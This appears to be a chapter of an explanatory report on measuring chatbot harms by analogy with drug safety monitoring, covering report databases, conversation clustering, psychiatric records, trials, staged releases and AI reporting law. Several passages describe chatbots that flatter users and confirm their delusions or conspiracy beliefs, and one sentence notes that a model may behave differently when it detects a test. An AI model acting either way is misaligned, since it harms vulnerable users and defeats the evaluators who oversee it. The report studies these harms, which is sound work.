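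A system for collecting reports of harm differs from an ordinary complaints service mainly in that it aggregates the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but academics found worrying trends only when they analysed the complaints together.

Pooling reports of harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the regretted videos, and that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

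Dai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A company that runs its own reporting system can fix a fault quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organisation can go to the press or the courts, but it usually lacks usage data and may run out of money. A threshold for action would be most useful if the company had to publish it in advance. Without that requirement, a company has a lot of freedom in interpreting its own data, as Merck did when it chose when to stop counting deaths.

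In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government system for reporting harms from AI, modelled on adverse event reporting for drugs, aircraft and computer security. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users and other businesses could report lesser harms voluntarily. Agencies would share the reports, so a report of a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA.

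Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems. They want researchers to have access to anonymised data. They also recommend protecting companies that report promptly from punishment, unless the companies have been wilfully negligent. NASA's aviation system similarly lets pilots report near misses in confidence and shields them from some penalties.

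A short list of incidents that must be reported would help with sudden, serious failures but would do little to reveal diffuse harm. A heart attack is severe enough to be on such a list, but most doctors would not have reported one in a patient on Vioxx because they did not suspect the drug. Gailmard and colleagues chose a narrow list because too many vague reports could overwhelm the agency. Dai and colleagues want anyone to be able to report an experience that seems wrong, which would bring in more noise but could also reveal harms that no one anticipated. The two approaches could work together if the agency took voluntary reports as seriously as mandatory ones.

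*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends adverse event reporting. The endorsement isn't independent, because Gailmard and Spence helped write the report and their co-author Daniel Ho was a senior adviser.

A third group, Longpre and colleagues, proposed a scheme in 2025 for disclosing flaws in AI systems. According to Dai and colleagues, it includes a standard worksheet for describing a flaw, a procedure for reporting it and a review of the legal issues. Software companies have long used such schemes for security bugs. They suit faults that an engineer can reproduce and fix, such as a chatbot revealing private data in response to a particular prompt. They are less suited to a harm that appears only as a higher rate across thousands of conversations, because there may be no single answer that anyone can identify as faulty.

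Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, compare each step of drug monitoring with what healthcare AI would need. They want reports to include the system's version, the hardware and other software used, and the events leading up to the error. They also call for shared terms, like those MedDRA provides for side effects, and for documents that tell doctors and patients about known harms.

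Their substitute for rechallenge, in which a patient takes a suspected drug again, is to repeat the conditions that produced the error, which can be safer. Engineers could replay a conversation on the same version of a chatbot to see whether the chatbot again encourages a false belief. But a replay tests only the chatbot's answers, not whether they caused the user's psychosis.

### A worked example with two chatbots

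Suppose a public database holds 2,000 reports on chatbot A and 5,000 on chatbot B. Some describe a delusion that the chatbot strengthened. Chatbot A's company has recently released a new version.

| Invented reports | Strengthened delusion | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, old version | 13 | 1,587 | 1,600 |
| Chatbot A, new version | 27 | 373 | 400 |
| Chatbot A, both versions | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
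| Chatbot B | 40 | 4,960 | 5,000 |

Delusions make up 2.0% of the reports on A and 0.8% of those on B, so the proportional reporting ratio is 2.0/0.8, or 2.5. The chi-squared statistic is about 18. This counts as a signal by the British and Australian criteria for drugs.

The ratio is 1.0 for A's old version and 6.75/0.8, or about 8.4, for the new version, a difference that is not visible in the combined figure. So the company may need to withdraw only the update.

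Recording the version also makes the signal appear sooner. Suppose the database had received only the first 50 reports on the new version, 3 of them about delusions. Without version labels, A would have 16 reports of delusions out of 1,650, and a ratio of 1.2. With labels, the new version's ratio would be 7.5, again enough for a signal. Three reports are weak evidence, but they would justify reading the conversations.

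Few users know which version of the AI they are using, and the company may change it without telling them. The app would therefore have to attach the version to each report automatically, along with any settings or stored memories that affect the answers.

The analysis also needs agreed outcome codes. Suppose the staff who handle B's reports file 25 of the 40 delusions under "inaccurate answer". Delusions would then make up only 0.3% of B's reports, and the ratio for A's old version would rise from 1.0 to 2.7, a false signal caused entirely by coding. Agreeing on codes will be harder than it was for drugs, because people use the same chatbot for many purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) similarly notes that harms may vary widely in form, setting and who is affected.

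Finding a fair comparison product may be the hardest part. If people use B mostly for programming, it will attract few reports of delusions however it behaves, and A will look dangerous by comparison. If A and B strengthen delusions equally often, the ratio will be 1 and the analysis will not detect the problem in either. Drug regulators can compare a medicine with thousands of very different ones, but there are only a few leading chatbots, and they work in similar ways. Comparing a new version with the previous one avoids some of these problems, but it can detect only harms that the update has increased or reduced.

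Even with all this information, the ratio would not show how many users had been harmed, and publicity could distort it, as it did for Vioxx.

### Users who do not suspect the chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues argue that users noticed the problem because it was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny enough to share.

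Many harms from AI are harder for the user to notice than a heart attack. A doctor who reported a heart attack on Vioxx had to suspect the drug, but the heart attack itself was obvious. Someone who depends on a chatbot may think of it as a good friend, and someone with a delusion believes it is true, so neither sees a reason to complain while the harm is happening.

The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes Jim, who had a mental health crisis after talking to the chatbot Grok. A few months later, when he had already recovered, he came across an article about the Human Line Project by chance. Another man, Brooks, demanded accountability from his chatbot only after his delusion had ended, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. He now helps run the Human Line Project's support meetings and is suing OpenAI.

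Both men could describe what had happened because they had recovered. A collection of such accounts will include few from people who are still deluded, so it may give a misleading picture of how these episodes develop and how long they last. Many reports will also arrive months late, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

This can also distort comparisons between products when the more harmful product makes its users less likely to report harm. In another invented example, chatbots A and B have the same number of users and attract the same number of other complaints. A strengthens delusions in 300 people and B in 100. But A is more persuasive, so only 3% of the people it harms realise and report it, compared with 9% for B. Each chatbot then has 9 reports, and the ratio is about 1, although A has harmed three times as many people.

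Families and friends can report some harms that users do not. Dai and colleagues would accept such reports, for example from someone whose partner's chatbot keeps calling the partner a "chosen one". Doctors could report too, if they asked patients about chatbots. But a person who has withdrawn from friends and family may have nobody left to notice the harm. And if an assistant gives slightly poor financial advice, nobody may ever know that better advice would have left the user richer.

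Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies may be unable to see some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and that detecting them depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They are right that a company's logs don't show whether a user later went into hospital. But the people affected may not see the harm either, because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, harms spread over thousands of people may be unobservable in any individual.

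### Harms that nobody was looking for

The best argument for collecting reports is that they can reveal kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. Researchers usually have to choose an outcome before they search medical records or run a trial, but users can report any harm they notice.

Accounts of "spiritual delusions" involving ChatGPT appeared in Reddit discussions before national magazines covered them. Many of these episodes had been going on for weeks, so Dai and colleagues do not think the April 2025 update fully explains them. The accounts could not show how common the problem was or whether the chatbot had caused it, but they gave researchers a reason to investigate.

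Online posts can also reveal new ways of using a product. Jessica Dai and colleagues analysed three years of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to increase substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The researchers concluded that someone watching the forum could have spotted the change almost as it happened. The change would have been an early reason to study emotional dependence, much as the prostacyclin research was an early reason to study heart attacks in people taking Vioxx.

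Vaccine monitoring shows how reports can lead to better evidence. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in recently vaccinated people. Researchers then analysed reports in the American vaccine database, which helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that routinely breaking the reports down by age and sex could have revealed this sooner.

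Myocarditis is rare in young men and appeared within days of vaccination, so it was much easier to detect from reports than heart attacks on Vioxx or loneliness among chatbot users. A sudden psychotic episode in someone with no history of mental illness is somewhere in between. It is striking enough for a family or doctor to report, even if the patient does not.

If the reporting form offers only a menu of known harms, people with a new kind of problem will choose the nearest option or give up. A better form would let them describe what happened in their own words and attach the conversation if they wished. Trained staff could then code the reports, as they do for drugs, and reread the original descriptions when a new pattern appeared.

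## Measuring AI harm with usage data, health records and experiments

People who do not suspect that a chatbot has harmed them will not report it, but researchers can look for harm without relying on reports. They can search the company's records of conversations, look for illness among chatbot users in hospital files, or choose at random who uses a chatbot and who does not. The equivalent methods worked for Vioxx because researchers could find out both who had taken the drug and who had had a heart attack. For AI, information about what happened to users is mostly missing.

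### Searching conversations without reading them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyses conversations with a tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these lists to group the summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title and description for each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

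Analysts see only the clusters. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final clusters. That result is not a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes ways to extract private information from Clio's output.

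Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough for regular monitoring.

With Clio, analysts do not have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. A new kind of harm could show up in the same way if it was common enough. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. If a new type of delusion appeared in 1 conversation in 10,000, a run on 100,000 would contain about ten examples, which Clio would discard or absorb into a larger cluster. To reach 50, analysts would need to include at least 500,000 conversations. The minimum cluster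 size protects privacy, but it also hides the rare and striking events that user reports are best at finding.

### What the conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

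Severe cases of possible reality distortion, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, accounted for 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

The researchers call this "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did. They did find signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had supported. The true share is probably higher, since few people go back to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out.

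In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a complaint button would have missed many of them. Problems also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. But users chose which conversations to rate, and the mix of users doing so may have changed. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the increase to any particular model version from these data.

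*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT. The news site Platformer converted them into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
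| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis or suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention these problems to a chatbot. To know whether 0.07% is high, OpenAI would need the background rate in comparable people who do not use chatbots, and it has no conversations from them to search.

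Detection errors also matter a lot when the condition being counted is rare. Suppose that 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 400 of them but also flags 300 other people by mistake. It would report 700 cases, or 0.07% of users, and 43% of those cases would be false. If the true number doubled, the reported total would rise by only 57%, so the errors would hide part of the increase, as false diagnoses in hospital records do. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives, and warns that later figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. Measuring a trend would require running the same detector on old and new conversations.

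OpenAI also reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. In a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The update therefore looked more effective in the test than in real use. Both figures describe ChatGPT's replies and do not measure whether fewer users became ill. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a detector that examines only the chatbot's side of a conversation, warns that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual user.

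Some harms may also develop too slowly to detect in a single conversation. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. If Claude had agreed a little too readily with the same person in 40 separate chats, each chat might have looked harmless.

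### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Psychiatric records can show that someone became ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026, then read the matching notes for patients with a psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. The researchers judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of them and set off new symptoms in three previously healthy people.

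A Danish team did a similar search in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, mostly by worsening delusions. Chatbots may have helped some other patients, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The Danish rate is about 70 per 100,000 patients and the American rate is 13 per 100,000. The Danish rate is higher partly because the Danish team also counted suicidal thoughts, mania and eating disorders. Neither rate is a good estimate of how common the problem is, because both searches could find a case only if staff had asked about chatbots and written down the answer. In this respect the studies are more like spontaneous reports than like the Kaiser Permanente study of Vioxx, which did not depend on anyone suspecting the drug.

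The same weakness affects the trend. Staff at Vanderbilt recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for agreeing too readily with users, in May 2024. But the months after the release also covered more than half of the study period, and chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, attributes part of the rise in his data to greater awareness among staff.

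Bergson and colleagues suggest that their prevalence of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the 0.013% is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are shares of users and messages in the general population.

Their most useful finding may be that 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. This could mean that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, or that doctors ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic. Neither team claims to have shown that chatbots caused the harm.

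### What it would take to link chats to diagnoses

Kaiser could study Vioxx because it held both the prescriptions and the diagnoses. For a similar study of a chatbot, the AI company would have to supply a record of who used which version, when and for how long, and hospitals and death registers would have to supply the outcomes. An independent body would then have to match accounts to patients and give researchers the data without names. Matching would be difficult because an account may have only an email address attached to it, more than one person may share it, and one person may use several chatbots.

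Researchers would also need comparable people who used the chatbot little or not at all, and information about everyone's earlier mental health. They would have no reliable diagnosis to search for, because "AI-associated psychosis" is a description and not an established diagnosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots. Researchers could instead do what the Vioxx studies did with heart attacks and count all first episodes of psychosis, or all psychiatric admissions, without asking doctors to decide which ones a chatbot had caused.

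Privacy is a serious obstacle. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined about 179,000 ChatGPT conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. In 632 conversations, users included direct identifiers such as patient numbers. Removing names from such data would not make it anonymous, so linking it to health records would require either each user's consent or a law with strict controls on access.

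Researchers have already studied chat logs alongside health information with people's consent, on a small scale. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's conversations with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. In the longest period examined, people with more severe symptoms used about 31 first-person pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 25 for the others. In chats from the two weeks before the survey, the period the questionnaire covers, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Depression symptoms were weakly associated with the language in the logs, but the comparison does not show whether ChatGPT contributed to them. UCSF (2026), a medical university in San Francisco, announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records.

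Even if usage data were perfectly linked to health records, it could be unclear whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) is a survey of people's psychosis risk and chatbot use at a single point in time, so it cannot separate cause from effect. Someone who is becoming manic may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. Heavy use would then come before the hospital admission even if the chatbot was harmless. A case-crossover study, which compares patients with themselves at different times, would not solve this, because the illness changes their behaviour. The same problem arose with the Dutch man who received Vioxx for chest pain.

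Researchers could use chat logs to check whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or in the chatbot's, and whether the chatbot then added to it. This would be stronger evidence than a prescription date but weaker than random assignment.

### Trials of chatbots and wellbeing

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

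At the end of the trial, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This became the trial's most widely quoted result, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The team's preregistered questions, listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the type of voice and topic, not the amount of use.

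The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. Loneliness was 0.03 to 0.04 points lower with a voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 4. This result is less reliable because the researchers adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, which the assigned voice had changed. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Adjusting for something the assignment affected can bring back the differences between groups that randomisation removes. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one.

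In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal calculations of an open model to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. The team, from Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

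The warmer settings made people more attached. Participants' sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder settings, and they were more interested in having an AI companion in future. But their average emotional health was the same, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) Social health did not differ significantly either. A sizeable average effect on emotional health over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but this does not rule out serious harm to a few people. If the warm settings had caused a crisis in 1 user in 1,000, the whole trial would have contained only one or two cases.

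In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.03), and people in that group reported more contact with others. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help that they would normally have sought from AI. The group's mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

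This trial is the most direct evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, but the evidence is not strong. Participants knew which group they were in. Those asked to give up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while those asked to give it up for one day could earn $5.71. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the others. The researchers got similar results when they corrected for the uneven dropout, but they could use only what they knew about the people who left. The trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one it found. The p-value of 0.028 would just miss the usual threshold if adjusted for testing two main outcomes, loneliness and mood.

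The two later trials do not necessarily conflict, because Kirk and colleagues added short conversations to people's lives, while Zhao and colleagues removed a tool that people had built into their routines. Results for one product also do not necessarily apply to another. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish, users' sense of belonging improved compared with a control group.

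None of the three chatbot trials kept people on their assigned treatment for more than four weeks. For longer periods, researchers have had to rely on observational studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and followed up about a year later, when only 37% of them responded. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing responses, but the result still depends on their assumptions about the 63% who did not reply.

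### How many people a trial of a rare harm would need

A trial of loneliness can be small because every participant has a loneliness score. How much a trial can show about a rare event, such as a heart attack on Vioxx, depends on the number of events. *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a trial in which doctors watched 100 patients use a Google chatbot before an appointment and never had to stop a session. As with drug trials before approval, the true rate of sessions that needed stopping could still have been as high as 3%.

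Consider an outcome with a background rate of 15 per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the suicide rate in the United States. Suppose that using a chatbot raises it by a fifth, to 18 per 100,000. The formula used earlier for Vioxx gives 945 events for a relative risk of 1.2. With two groups of equal size, the average rate is 16.5 per 100,000, so the trial needs:

945 ÷ (16.5/100,000) ≈ 5.7 million person-years

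The trial would need 5.7 million people, 52 times as many as for heart attacks at the same relative risk, because the background rate is 52 times lower. Over a year, about 430 people in the group without the chatbot would have the event, compared with about 515 in the group with it, so the result would depend on about 86 extra cases.

No university could run such a trial, but a large AI service has more than enough users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so 5.7 million is about 0.6% of them. If a relative risk of 1.2 applied to all 900 million, there would be 27,000 extra cases a year, about as many as Vioxx caused annually in the United States by Graham's highest estimate. This is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether the true relative risk is above, below or equal to 1.

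A trial could be much smaller if researchers knew who was vulnerable. Suppose the chatbot doubles the risk for 1% of users, whose background rate is 300 per 100,000, and doesn't change the risk for anyone else. The average relative risk is still 1.2. But a trial restricted to the vulnerable group would need only 65 events, or about 14,400 person-years, which is 400 times fewer than a trial of all users would need. It would be hard to justify giving vulnerable people a chatbot to see whether it harmed them. Researchers could more easily justify randomly choosing some who already use one to receive extra safeguards or help to stop.

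### Staged releases and holdout groups

AI companies can randomise users without recruiting anyone. In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small share of users first, then to more, and finally to everyone. If the company chooses the early users at random, the users still on the old version are a fair comparison group.

A staged release would work very well for detecting problems that are visible in conversations. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% of users a week, detecting a 20% rise in flagged signs of psychosis or mania within one week would take about 1.2 million users, half on each version. Dai and colleagues say OpenAI failed to catch the April 2025 problem beforehand partly because it was hard to anticipate how people would use ChatGPT. A staged release reduces that difficulty because real users supply the conversations.

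Flagged conversations are a proxy for illness, as ulcers seen through an endoscope were a proxy for serious bleeding in the early Vioxx trials. A warmer chatbot might lead more people to mention delusions they already had, which would increase the number of flags without any change in users' health. A colder chatbot might drive vulnerable users to a competitor and so look safer than it was.

A staged release would usually end too soon to detect a change in illness itself. If 10 million people used each version for a week, an outcome with a background rate of 15 per 100,000 a year would occur about 29 times among users of the old version. If the new version raised the risk by a fifth, the outcome would occur about 35 times among its users. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

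A holdout group, which lasts longer, consists of users whom the company randomly keeps on an older version or without a particular feature to measure the effects. For example, a company might release a memory feature to 99% of users and withhold it from 1% for a year. Because the larger group would have so many events, nearly all the uncertainty would come from the holdout group. To detect a relative risk of 1.2, the holdout group would need about 236 events, or 1.6 million person-years. Following fewer than 1 in 500 ChatGPT users for one year would provide that many.

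The company would still have to find out who had become ill. If it could link only 1% of its 900 million users to health records, a 1% holdout would include just 90,000 people with known outcomes, and the study would take about 17 years. Assigning half of the linked users to each version would shorten that to about eight months. So a company would do better to run a large holdout in places where it can link users to health records than a tiny one everywhere.

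A holdout group also needs an independent board to check the results as they arrive, using a sequential test, and to end the comparison if one version proves more dangerous. Merck's larger Alzheimer's trial had no such board.

### How a chatbot differs from a drug

Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, but AI models can change within weeks. OpenAI compared its October 2025 version of GPT-5 with one released seven weeks earlier, on 15 August. To detect the rare harm in the calculation above within seven weeks, researchers would have to follow about 43 million people. They could combine data from several versions, but a harmless version would then dilute the effect of a dangerous one. If a harm took 18 months to develop, users would have used many versions by then, and nobody could tell which was responsible.

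AI use also has no standard dose. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average daily use ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, and an hour of help with programming is not the same exposure as an hour of talk about a conspiracy. Harm does not always increase with dose, either. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and declined when the model was made warmer. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but how much they used it each day made no difference.

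Most people never took Vioxx, so researchers had plenty of non-users to compare with its users. Zhao and colleagues point out that the number of people who do not use AI is shrinking, and those left will increasingly be unusual in age, income or attitude. A trial that takes AI away from users avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of stopping, which is slightly different from the effect of use. Someone who has let friendships lapse over two years may not recover them in two weeks, so the trial may underestimate the harm. Losing a useful tool may also be unpleasant in itself, which would make AI look more beneficial than it is.

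Unlike painkillers, chatbots can directly affect people who don't use them. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude to write their romantic messages and sent them almost unchanged, so the recipients were exposed to Claude's influence without using it. If users pass a false belief on to friends in the comparison group, the two groups will look more alike than they should. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or schools to each group, but people in the same town resemble one another, so each participant adds less information. If 1% of the variation in loneliness lay between towns, a trial with 1,000 participants in each town would need about 11 times as many people as one that assigned people individually.

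Hospital records include codes for heart attacks but not for changes in belief, though trials can measure beliefs if researchers ask about them. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants who had talked to the warmer models were, after four weeks, about 5 points more inclined on a 100-point scale to believe that AI is really conscious. Effects on institutions are harder to measure. If newspapers, courts or universities gradually came to rely on the same few models and made similar mistakes, researchers would have no unaffected institutions to compare them with.

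A pill also acts the same way in a trial as at home, but an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test.

AI is easier to study than Vioxx in some ways. Researchers never knew how much Vioxx people actually took, but an AI company has a record of every message and when it was sent. These records can correct what people report about their own use. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others, but usage records from the participants who agreed to share them showed no significant difference between the groups.

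An AI company can randomly assign users to versions of a model at almost no cost, whereas the VIGOR trial of Vioxx needed 301 medical centres. The company can also withdraw a harmful version quickly, as happened with the April 2025 update, and users do not need to find a new doctor or prescription. Such a quick withdrawal is also easy to reverse after a false alarm, so the company has less reason to wait for proof of harm.

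### Which harms each method could find

| Harm | Searching conversations | Linked health records | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update that endorses delusions more often | Yes, within days | Only if many people became ill | Yes, through a staged release |
| A one-fifth rise in suicide or first-episode psychosis | No, only warning signs | Yes, with millions of people, but confounding could mislead | Yes, but only with linked outcomes |
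| Loneliness or emotional dependence | Partly, if users mention it | Rarely, because doctors seldom record it | Yes, with regular surveys |
| Slightly worse financial decisions | Only if experts check the advice | No | Yes, with users' financial data |
| A shared shift in beliefs | Partly, among users | No | Only the part that does not spread to the comparison group |

Searching conversations is the only one of these methods that large AI companies already use at scale, and it is good at catching sudden changes in a chatbot's behavior. Random assignment could answer most of the other questions if someone collects the outcomes. Health records are most useful for detecting severe illness and death, which surveys miss because the people affected are unlikely to answer them.

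None of these methods could reliably detect a harm that develops over many years, affects users and non-users alike and leaves no record of harm to any individual. A gradual loss of trust in institutions would be one example. Researchers could measure the decline with repeated surveys, but they could not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. The Boston heart attack counts had the same weakness, although researchers there could at least compare the counts before and after Vioxx was withdrawn.

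## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

AI companies could run most of these studies themselves, but they are in much the same position as Merck. They hold the logs, largely decide which studies to run and what to publish, interpret the results, and earn money when people use the product. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, for example, comes from conversations that outsiders cannot see. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of how much 14 major developers disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, but only 15% for information about how people used the models and with what effects.

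An AI company's income may also be more closely tied to the harm than Merck's was. Causing heart attacks did not help Vioxx sell. But Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe problems, and the warmer models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made people more attached. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to a competitor.

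Outsiders often know less about an AI model than they knew about Vioxx. Merck had to run trials to get the drug approved, and it sent the results of its VIGOR trial to the FDA, whose reviewers then published their own analysis. No American agency has to approve a general-purpose chatbot, and no law requires a trial of its effects on users' health. There is also no prescribing doctor to consider whether the product suits a vulnerable person or to ask later how that person is doing.

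The European Union has the closest thing to an approval step. A company that follows the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report on each model explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code, the company must also update the report before releasing a change that seriously undermines that explanation. But the company does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

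AI companies have less reason than Merck to fear bad news about a single version, because they can withdraw that version and keep selling the product. Merck could not change the molecule, so evidence of harm threatened all $2.5 billion of Vioxx's annual sales. An AI company would have more to fear if the harm came from a trait users like in every version, such as warmth.

### Reporting duties and their dates

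The table lists the main duties in Europe and the United States, along with a voluntary American agreement. The European dates for high-risk systems come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
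| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
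| New York, RAISE Act | Serious safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | None; companies agree to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | The auditors | Signed 29 September 2026 |

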